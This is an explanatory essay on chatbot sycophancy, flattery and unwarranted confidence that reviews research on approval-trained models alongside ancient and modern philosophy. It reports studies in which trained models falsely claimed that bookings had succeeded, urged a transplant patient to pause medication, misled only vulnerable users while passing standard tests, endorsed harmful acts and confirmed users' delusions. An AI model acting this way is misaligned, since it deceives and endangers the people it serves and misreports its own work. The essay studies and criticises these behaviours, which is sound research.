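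The original researchers defended the restrictions, which their paper does not mention, as a realistic picture of evaluators who lack time and information. They have a point, since nobody can read several thousand words in three minutes. But a real developer would normally let the chatbot see the document it has to answer questions about. The study is best read as evidence about cases like the council's licence fee, where the judge cannot check the claim, but in an extreme form where the chatbot does not know the answer either. In those conditions, training on approval did produce arguments that misled real people. The comparison with a model rewarded for correctness probably came from the same pipeline, so it needs a rerun too.

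Similarly, the correlation that *Machine Bullshit* reports does not show whether the raters, the reward model or the earlier example replies were responsible.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings from users instead of annotators. Other language models played the users, talking to a chatbot and giving its replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. They collected conversations, trained the model towards the best-rated and away from the worst-rated, and repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped improving.

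The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or opinions on politics. In the booking conversations, the reservation system always failed, but users could not see the error and tended to rate the chatbot lower for mentioning it. Training taught the model to claim that the booking had gone through. In an example from the version of the paper published in 2025, the model told a couple that it had reserved a rooftop table for their anniversary. In another, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the model suggested taking a little break.

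These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, but the researchers had designed the ratings so that harmful replies would often score highly. In the risky-choice conversations, simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rewarded the chatbot for it, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a chatbot, but not how common such ratings are.

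The most important result came from emotional support conversations in which the researchers made only 2 per cent of users likely to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave the other users appropriate advice. The notes did not have to suggest gullibility, because the model could tell the groups apart by other differences in their background.

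The formula from Shapira and colleagues explains how this can happen, since it applies to each prompt separately and the prompt includes whatever the model knows about the user. Suppose a model initially agrees with every user 30 per cent of the time. Agreement scores a point higher than correction for 2 per cent of users and a point lower for the rest. At β = 5, agreement rises to about 98 per cent for the small group and falls to 0.3 per cent for everyone else. Average agreement falls to about 2 per cent, so the model would look much improved on a test of all users together. Williams and colleagues saw something similar in practice, where a model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users was indistinguishable from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

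Klenk's politician would have given voters whatever speech moved them, but readers have to imagine the careless voters for themselves. The simulations include both kinds of audience. The same model gives one user a reason not to use drugs and tells another to go ahead, because the two users would reward different replies. If the simulations are a fair guide, a model trained this way fails Klenk's condition that the influencer would have chosen another method if the first had not revealed reasons. The same process produced both the harmful advice and the appropriate advice that most users received.

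When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not match the process that produces a reply. Even if it did, training had selected the advice for its ratings, however the model justified it. The example shows why Klenk looks for a system's purpose in its function.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training, even up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful replies, though it improved the model's results on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful helped more. But in the booking conversations, the filtered model stopped lying about reservations and instead tried to talk users out of making them, which was harder to detect.

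The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so using larger models did not solve the problem. They did not run the experiment on real users, partly because repeatedly deploying a harmful model would raise ethical problems. Instead, they cited the 2024 experiment with human evaluators as evidence that their simulation was realistic. That evidence is weaker now because of the challenge co-written by Micah Carroll, who also co-led the work on simulated users. He and his co-authors distinguish training on annotators' ratings from training on users' ratings, and say that training on users' ratings has caused real products to mislead people.

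Williams and colleagues give a reason the two should differ. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so training can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. It can learn much more about a user from their messages and stored history. It can also learn about annotators when they write the prompts themselves, as the crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF, because their messages contain clues about who will rate the reply.

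## Agreement with the user as a form of flattery

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that encouraged the few simulated users who would reward encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. Most people would call a person who behaved like that a flatterer. Ancient Greek writers on flattery were more specific about what is wrong with telling people what they want to hear than the modern word "sycophancy" is.

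### Three ancient accounts and their modern relatives

In Plato's *Gorgias*, which W.R.M. Lamb translated in 1925, Socrates compares a cook with a doctor. Both recommend food, but the cook knows only what tastes good and passes this off as knowledge of what is healthy. Socrates calls cookery flattery disguised as medicine. He objects that flattery "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best", and that it cannot explain the nature of what it offers or why it works. It relies on guesswork and uses the pleasure of the moment as bait. Socrates later applies the word to anyone who gratifies the soul without asking whether this makes it better or worse.

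Nothing in this definition requires a lie. The cook's food really is delicious, and the cook may wish the customers well.

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, divides Plato's flatterers into two types. The obsequious person tries to please with no further purpose, while the flatterer does it for money or what money buys. The person who quarrels with everything is at the opposite extreme. Aristotle places a friendly disposition, for which he has no name, between these extremes. Someone with this disposition likes to give pleasure but will cause a small pain for the sake of a greater good later.

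Skilled flatterers look like friends, so Plutarch, a Greek essayist writing around AD 100, proposed tests for distinguishing them in *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*. He thought that friends have settled tastes, whereas a flatterer adopts the tastes of whoever is present. One test is to pretend to change your mind about something you used to admire and see whether your companion changes too. Another is frankness, which friends offer and flatterers avoid, though Plutarch warned that clever flatterers imitate it by scolding people over trifles and ignoring their serious faults.

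Modern accounts of manipulation help explain why flattery is worse than bad manners. On Noggle's trickery account, flattery is manipulation when the flatterer intends people to think better of themselves or their plans than they should. On Klenk's account, it is manipulation when the flatterer chooses a compliment because it will please, not because it shows the hearer anything. A true compliment given only to win a favour is probably not manipulation on Noggle's account, since the hearer ends up with an accurate belief, but it is on Klenk's, which is closer to Plato's view on this point.

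*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes flattery as excessive praise that can consist of accurate statements, with the good points exaggerated and the faults left out. It also cites studies in which praise from a computer pleased people who knew it was insincere, so flattery need not be hidden to work.

### Pleasure without regard to what is best

These writers suggest checking whether a chatbot aims to please, whether it disregards what is good for the user, whether it adapts to the individual user, and whether anyone profits.

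A reply can be approved in training without being one that would please the user. An annotator who checks the sums, for example, can approve of a reply that would disappoint the owner of the breakfast van. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings is closer to what Plato called flattery, because the person the reply pleases also gives the rating.

His complaint that flatterers cannot explain what they do fits the reward model better than the chatbot. If asked why the van plan is a good one, a chatbot can produce reasons at any length. The reward model produces only a score, learned from records of which reply judges preferred. A defender of approval training can answer that a doctor's prescriptions could also be recorded without reasons, and a system that copied them would still recommend medicine. The outcome depends on who the judges are, and in the contest Plato imagines, the doctor starves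 because the jury consists of boys, or of men as foolish as boys.

It is easier to test whether chatbots disregard what is good for users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They ran the models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, between March and August 2025. *Science* published an expanded version of the study in March 2026.

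The researchers used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a professional columnist or from a user of the discussion site Reddit. Among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the person had done, people endorsed it 39 per cent of the time and the models between 77 and 94 per cent.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which the top comment said that they were. The models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases.
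- About 6,500 statements describing harmful or questionable acts, such as deceiving someone. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek.

In one post from the second set, the writer found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top comment explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

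Cheng and colleagues also report that, overall, models affirm users' actions 50 per cent more than people do. For the expanded version, the news agency AP and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* both put the figure at 49 per cent. The Decoder also lists a result for each set of messages: 48, 51 and 47 per cent. These are differences in percentage points, and the overall figure seems to be their average. On the requests for advice, the models' average was about 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate of 39 per cent. The other two sets have no ordinary human rate to compare with. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng's team picked only posts with an unfavourable verdict, and the comparison for the harmful statements includes no human replies.

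The main figures for advice leave out replies that took no clear position, which made up 57 to 86 per cent of the total, depending on the model. If those replies are included, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in about 39 per cent of its replies, compared with 12 per cent for people, but two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, endorsed users about as rarely as people did. The 51 per cent on the Reddit posts is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a model answering at random would find the writer not at fault half the time. The requests for advice are the best evidence that most of these models tend to side with the user, but the models were compared with popular comments and columnists' replies, which may be blunter than a wise friend's would be.

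### Fitting the hearer

Researchers now test chatbots in a way close to Plutarch's test of changing one's mind. Du and colleagues describe models that abandon a position when the user objects. If the objection contains no argument, the model has followed the user rather than reasons. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told AP that models become more sycophantic as users become more emphatic. Emphasis alone gives the model no evidence that the user is right. Earlier research found similar effects, including a rise in inappropriate agreement when a model receives a short profile of the user.

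Human flatterers steer a conversation towards subjects that invite a compliment, while chatbots, according to Du and colleagues, mostly respond to opinions or feelings that users have already revealed. This suggests that users could take the simple precaution of asking about a plan without saying whose it is or what they think of it.

Human flattery also often has an audience, whereas a user normally reads a chatbot's praise alone. Colleagues who watch someone fawn over the manager can roll their eyes, and the manager may notice.

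### Who gains

Aristotle distinguishes flatterers, who please others for their own gain, from obsequious people, who do so without that aim. A chatbot gets no money or promotion from pleasing anyone, so by his classification one that agrees too readily is obsequious. If anyone is a flatterer, it is the company that profits from the chatbot.

Companies have something to gain from sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received affirming replies were 13 per cent more willing to use the model again for similar questions. The researchers infer that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, Ishtiaque Ahmed, a University of Toronto computer scientist who did not take part in the study, similarly compares chatbots with social media that learn what keeps each person coming back.

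That is evidence of a motive but not of a plan. Users who are willing to return also don't necessarily make the company money, because many pay nothing and answering their questions costs money. Flattery can also backfire, as it did with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Whether the flatterer gains anything affects Aristotle's choice of label more than it affects the charge of manipulation. Neither Plato's definition of flattery nor Klenk's criterion for manipulation requires the flatterer to profit. Someone who tells every friend that their business plan is brilliant, just to make them happy, still leaves them unprepared if the business fails.

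### Whether praise and agreement are the same thing

Flattery usually suggests compliments, but most research on chatbots measures agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the two have a common source inside a model. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. Answering 5 is sycophantic agreement. Calling the user brilliant is sycophantic praise, whatever answer the model gives. If the user had correctly said 6, agreeing would be genuine agreement.

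The researchers recorded a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each stage of processing, while it handled examples with and without each behaviour. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction associated with that behaviour. They added this direction to the model's activity while it was answering. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model endorse more false sums, but had little effect on praise or on agreement with correct sums. They could also increase praise without much change in agreement. The main tests used a version of the Qwen3 model, and the same pattern appeared in two other models.

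The model's internal activity was almost identical in the early stages of processing whether it was genuinely agreeing with a correct user or sycophantically agreeing with a mistaken one. The activity differed in later stages, although the two replies can look the same.

The team also limited its main analysis to questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so ignorance doesn't explain the false agreement. A model that behaves this way is more like a courtier who sees the king's error and keeps quiet than like Plato's cook, who flatters without knowing any better.

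Agreeing with a user's mistake and praising the user can both count as flattery, but they do different kinds of damage. Agreeing with a false sum leaves the user with the wrong number and gives little pleasure beyond sparing them a correction. Calling someone brilliant before giving the right answer is empty, but the user still gets the answer. Praise does more harm when the reply contains no correct answer to compare it with. The van owner who hears that the idea is bold, for example, may take this as a judgement of the business.

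Given this result, training a chatbot to stop complimenting people may not reduce its tendency to endorse their mistakes, and users who notice fewer compliments may trust it more. However, the evidence comes mainly from arithmetic and simple facts. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not distinguish deserved praise from undeserved, and they did not study endorsement of people's actions, which Cheng's team measured.

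### What affirmation does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments for the first version of their paper. In one, 804 people read a description of a conflict and imagined being the person asking for advice. In one of the stories, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. His sister-in-law hears the news and cries for the rest of the holiday. Reddit users judged that he was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had said he wasn't. Half the participants read GPT-4o's reply, and half read a version rewritten to agree with Reddit.

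In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as not inviting a sibling to a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers secretly instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. Both versions had to be polite and empathetic.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. The table gives the average for people who used the affirming chatbot relative to the average for people who used the disapproving one.

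| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

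On the seven-point scales, people who used the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right about their own conflict and about half a point less willing to repair it. They answered the survey straight after one conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see who apologised. The expanded version adds another experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. The Decoder reports that when participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirming ones.

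Neutral delivery did not remove the effect. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers wrote each reply in both a warm, friendly style and a more machine-like one, and the style made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told AP that the verdict on the user's actions is what matters. This fits the distinction between praise and agreement, since the replies agreed with the user equally in both styles. Telling people in the later experiment that a reply came from an AI did not protect them either.

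Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. When they wrote freely about the conversation, 7 per cent of those with the affirming chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those with the disapproving one. Plato meant flattery like this, which passes for impartial advice, when he described cookery disguised as medicine.

In the transcripts, the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten of its replies, far less often than the disapproving version. The sibling's hurt feelings are a reason to apologise, so a reply that omits them leaves out a reason relevant to the user's decision. In this experiment the omission came from the researchers' instruction, not from approval training. But users preferred the chatbot that left the reason out, and training on their approval would pick up that preference.

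### Warmth and deserved agreement

One objection to treating all this as a vice is that people in distress need kindness and people who are right deserve to hear it. Someone who apologises for everything may be better off learning that they did nothing wrong. Aristotle would agree, since his friendly person enjoys giving pleasure and he faults the quarrelsome person as much as the flatterer.

The objection has some force against Cheng's live experiment. The researchers counted a lower willingness to apologise as a harm, which assumes that participants owed someone an apology. The Reddit verdicts at least support that assumption in the experiment with imagined conflicts. For the live conversations, however, the researchers deliberately chose situations in which either side might have a case, so some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise.

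One chatbot approved of everything and the other disapproved of everything. They match Aristotle's two extremes, but neither matches the friend, who stands between them. The table shows the difference between the two chatbots, but not how much of it is due to the flatterer and how much to the critic. The Decoder lists the lack of a truly neutral comparison among the study's limitations.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the affirming chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng's team measured different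 outcomes, so both results can be correct. But some of the effect in their live experiment may have come from a disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves.

A better test of flattery would use a chatbot that agrees when the user is right and objects when the user is wrong, with equal warmth. Neither team tested such a chatbot. The neutral chatbot is not a substitute, because a friend who knows that the van will lose £70 a day does not offer a balanced survey of opinions.

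### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim's team focused on longer use. They assigned 1,364 people in the United States to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The affirming group spent no less time with others, and the team detected no change in their intellectual humility (their readiness to accept that they might be wrong).

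The researchers think the affirming chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People felt less understood by the AI than by the humans in their lives, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 points with the affirming one. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. The drop is small, and the team preregistered it only as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated.

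A shorter experiment by the same team, with 391 people, comes close to Plato's distinction between pleasure and benefit. Participants described a personal problem, discussed it with an affirming or a neutral chatbot, and rated the support they received. The affirming chatbot scored higher for emotional support, making them feel valued and giving them certainty. The researchers found no significant difference in ratings for practical advice or new perspectives.

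In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose the one they wanted to keep talking to. The affirming chatbot was the choice of 54.6 per cent. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. A developer who recorded only the choices would not see these reasons. Still, almost half the participants chose another chatbot, so a preference for affirmation is common but far from universal.

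### Agreement with delusions

The most serious reports concern people who came to believe plainly untrue things during months of conversation with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and about 21 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5 per cent showed delusional thinking.

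In one log, a user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations. The chatbot told the user that they had built a scaffolding for consciousness. This reply both praised the user and confirmed a false belief that the chatbot's own output had helped to create. In a few cases chatbots encouraged self-harm, and when users disclosed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them a third of the time.

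These logs do not represent ordinary use, because the participants volunteered, came through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, or had already appeared in the press, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study cannot estimate how often such spirals happen. It also cannot establish that sycophancy caused them, since people who are becoming deluded may get more agreement from a chatbot, just as emphatic users do. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels, about as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

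The 80 per cent figure also lacks a comparison. Chatbots affirm users in ordinary conversations too, and the study does not measure how often the same markers appear there. To find out whether agreement contributes to delusions, researchers would need logs of similar length from heavy users who came to no harm.

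## Unwarranted confidence and the trust people place in testimony

Flattery only works when there is something people want to hear. A breakfast van owner who asks which council office issues street-trading licences has no preferred answer, so flattery wouldn't mislead them, but a reply that confidently names the wrong office could.

### Two views of testimony

Most people know their date of birth and most of their geography by testimony, meaning that someone told them. Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to believe what they are told.

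One view, which goes back to David Hume, is that hearers need evidence that the source is reliable, such as a good record. Trusting a person is then much like trusting a thermometer. The other is the assurance view, which the philosopher Richard Moran has defended. On this view, people who tell you something also give you their word that it is true, and you can hold it against them if it turns out to be false.

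Chatbots fit the assurance view badly. If a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings whether or not it has intentions, as Stone and Stojnić hold, a reply can be worded as an assurance when nobody has given one. When Guinzburg caught ChatGPT inventing quotations, it produced a promise of "a full, honest response" and an explanation that it could usually read essays on Medium but not on Substack. It had not read the Medium essays either. A person who used those words would be staking their reputation on the correction. Nor do the developers give the assurance, because they warn users against accepting replies uncritically, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) notes.

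Hume's view is more favorable to chatbots, since a chatbot with a good record would deserve trust whether or not anyone took responsibility for what it said. But users seldom know a chatbot's record on the kind of question they are asking, so they have to judge the reply partly by how it sounds.

Trusting a confident speaker can be reasonable, and Klenk does not count trusting a credible source as being manipulated. He compares it with the recognition heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people favour the option they have heard of, for example by guessing that the more familiar of two cities is the larger. The shortcut is rational when familiar cities tend to be larger. Likewise, relying on a confident tone is rational when confident claims tend to be accurate. The match between how confident claims sound and how often they are true is called calibration.

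Calibration also affects whether testimony reveals reasons. A user who cannot check a claim has no reason to believe it except the source's reliability on that point. The reply's tone reveals that reason if its confidence matches the source's reliability. Otherwise, the tone only seems to reveal it.

### Why a confident tone normally carries information

Among people, sounding certain has a price. Suppose that a speaker who sounds certain gains 1 unit of influence, but loses 5 units of reputation if hearers find out that the claim was wrong. If the speaker has a chance $p$ of being right, certainty pays only when

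$$1 > 5\,(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.8$$

Listeners can then take a confident tone as a sign that the speaker is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. But if they discover only one error in five, the expected penalty for a wrong claim falls from 5 to 1. Speakers then benefit on average from sounding certain about any claim with the slightest chance of being true, so their tone carries almost no information.

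Approval training resembles the second case whenever raters cannot check the answer. If they also prefer a certain tone, training can produce that tone without the accuracy that normally goes with it. Some people, such as confident pundits, also escape the penalty for unwarranted confidence, so the difference between people and chatbots is one of degree. Listeners respond to the match between confidence and accuracy when they can see it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite research in which people relied more on human advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy.

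### Whether raters reward certainty

DeVilling claims that raters penalise replies that admit uncertainty, and that training therefore pushes models to assert things by default. His essay offers arguments but no new data. Other researchers' experiments support part of the claim.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated each reply's overall quality, another marked its errors, and a third judged how assertive it was. The researchers also checked 300 replies themselves to estimate the true error rates.

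The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive replies. By the researchers' count, the cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The cautious replies had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness and quality ratings were also strongly correlated, at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That figure is harder to interpret, since good replies may sound more assertive. The instruction to be cautious also told models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, which could make any reply worse.

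Raters may dislike doubt more than they like certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and strong phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected replies and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Strong phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95 per cent against 2.72, so raters favoured plain statements over both.

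This matters for experiments that build the effect into training. The reward in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a bonus for words such as "certainly" and "definitely", on the grounds that people rate confident replies more highly. Zhou's data suggest that a penalty for "perhaps" would be more realistic. The bonus also covers "yes", "correct" and "exactly", so it partly rewards agreement.

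A rater can have good reasons to dislike hedging. When asked how to make sloe gin, for example, Llama 2 gave no recipe and warned that making it at home could be tricky, might be illegal and might involve toxic ingredients. Hedged answers are also wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to state their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32 per cent of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53 per cent of those that expressed certainty. A rater who marked down hedged answers would therefore often have marked down worse ones. Such ratings would respond to reasons indirectly, with tone as a proxy for accuracy.

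Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed that explanation by giving five reward models pairs of replies that differed only in whether they began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible judge who knew the answer would rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in picking correct answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer was hedged.

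Four of the five reward models were close to the best available, and the fifth was an older one that Zhou's team had also tested. The results do not show how much of the bias each developer's raters caused, but a chatbot trained on these models' scores would learn to drop its hedges even when it was wrong.

The bias was also fairly easy to reduce. Fein's team found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it. The models then tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they had got wrong and direct answers on questions they had got right. The same technique did not work well on sycophancy.

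### Whether listeners trust the tone

A plain statement can sound as certain as one that includes the word "certainly". Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90 per cent of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and just as often when it was a plain statement. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time. Training could therefore make a chatbot sound sure just by removing its hedges.

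Longer replies also increase trust. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people read a model's explanations and estimate the chance that its answers were correct. One experiment varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. Long explanations raised people's confidence more than short ones, and short ones raised it more than a bare "I am sure that the answer is A". The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

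The models' internal confidence, meaning the probability a model assigned to its answer, was a better guide to correctness than people's ratings. If one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's confidence would be higher for the correct one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations rated the correct one higher only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Their ratings were more accurate when the researchers kept only those for explanations whose wording matched the internal confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date, but the method would work on newer models.

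People do, however, show some judgement about AI suggestions, though they still accept many wrong ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer differed from an AI system's suggestion switched to it 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question.

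Chatbots in 2026 answer far more questions correctly than the nine models Zhou tested, so Zhou's results do not describe them. But a more accurate chatbot can still sound just as sure when it is wrong, and the reward models that Fein's team tested in 2026 would encourage that confidence.

### What it costs to take certainty at face value

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 of the van owner's questions, always sounding certain, and 80 of the answers are true. Checking an answer takes £5 worth of time and always reveals any error. Acting on a false answer costs £40, for example because of a wasted trip or a late form.

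An owner who trusts the tone checks nothing and loses 20 × £40, or £800. An owner who knows that only 80 per cent of the answers are true expects to lose £8 on each unchecked answer, so it is worth paying £5 to check each one, or £500 in all. If the chatbot had been equally accurate but had varied its tone, it might have stated 60 answers as certain, all of them true, and marked the other 40 as even chances, with 20 of those true. The owner would then check only the 40 doubtful answers.

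| What the owner hears and believes | Answers checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer sounds certain, and the owner believes it | 0 | £800 |
| Every answer sounds certain, but the owner knows that 80% are true | 100 | £500 |
| The chatbot marks its doubtful answers | 40 | £200 |

An owner who takes the chatbot's tone at face value loses £300 more than one who knows its overall accuracy, and £600 more than one who hears its doubts. These differences depend on how much an error costs. If an error cost only £20, checking an answer that was 80 per cent likely to be true would not be worthwhile. The two owners who heard only certainty would then each lose £400, while the one who heard the doubts would still lose only £200.

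Researchers often measure this mismatch by expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of true answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. The chatbot that always sounds certain has one group, with a confidence of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.80, so its error is 0.20. A chatbot that attached "80 per cent sure" to every answer would have zero error, but the owner would still have to spend £500 on checks. A chatbot's stated confidence has to vary with the answers to be useful.

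### Whether users learn to discount the tone

An obvious reply is that if chatbots always sound certain, experienced users will learn to ignore how certain they sound, as most people do with advertisements.

Jones and colleagues tested how well people adjust their trust to a chatbot's record. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had secretly been told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the model always disagreed with the student's original answer. It persuaded 95 per cent of students if it had always been right before, and 61 per cent if it had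 always been wrong.

Across all four of the team's experiments, people who received feedback followed helpful assistants 67 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent. Users can therefore learn to discount an unreliable source, but only if they find out when it was wrong. The model was trying to persuade people, which an ordinary chatbot may not be, and the experiments did not vary its tone separately.

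Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is rare in everyday use. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the results of financial or career advice may come late and have several causes. The van owner will find out on arrival that it is the wrong council office, but someone who acts on bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years. Participants were also not suspicious of AI to begin with. In the fourth experiment, they trusted AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

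Zhou and colleagues found that early overconfidence can have lasting effects. People played 50 rounds of a quiz with an AI system and received feedback after each one. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five wrong answers that sounded certain, while another saw five right answers that sounded doubtful. In later rounds, when the wording matched the accuracy for both groups, people who had seen false confidence made the right choice 86 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for those who had seen false doubt. The groups had only 25 people each, but if false confidence quickly taught people to be careful, one would expect the first group to have done better.

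Even discounting the confident tone perfectly would leave a problem, as the calibration example shows. The owner who knows that 80 per cent of the answers are true still has to check all 100, because he or she cannot tell from the tone which 20 are false.

### Whether anyone exploits the trust

The phrase "exploiting people's trust" suggests that someone gains from it. A con artist who sounds certain gets the victim's money, but when a chatbot sends the van owner to the wrong office, it is not clear that anyone gains.

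"Exploitation" may therefore be the wrong word in many cases, but manipulation, like flattery, does not require anyone to profit. A critic does have to show that the confident tone was selected for its effect on people. Training on human ratings is good evidence of that, but the tone could also come from training on automatic checks, which can favour a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

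### What indifference adds to unreliability

Unwarranted confidence is a separate fault from unreliability, because a source that is sometimes wrong can still be candid about its doubts. Suppose a radio station auditions ten weather forecasters and asks listeners to rate them at the end of each broadcast, before the weather arrives. If listeners dislike the word "perhaps", the station will end up with a forecaster who never says it. That forecaster may be as accurate as the other nine. The complaint is that the word is missing because of the ratings, not because of the evidence.

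The two charges also call for different remedies. Greater accuracy answers the charge of unreliability but not the charge of indifference, because a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time could still sound equally sure of everything it says. To answer the charge of indifference, a developer would have to make how sure the chatbot sounds depend on how likely its answer is to be right.

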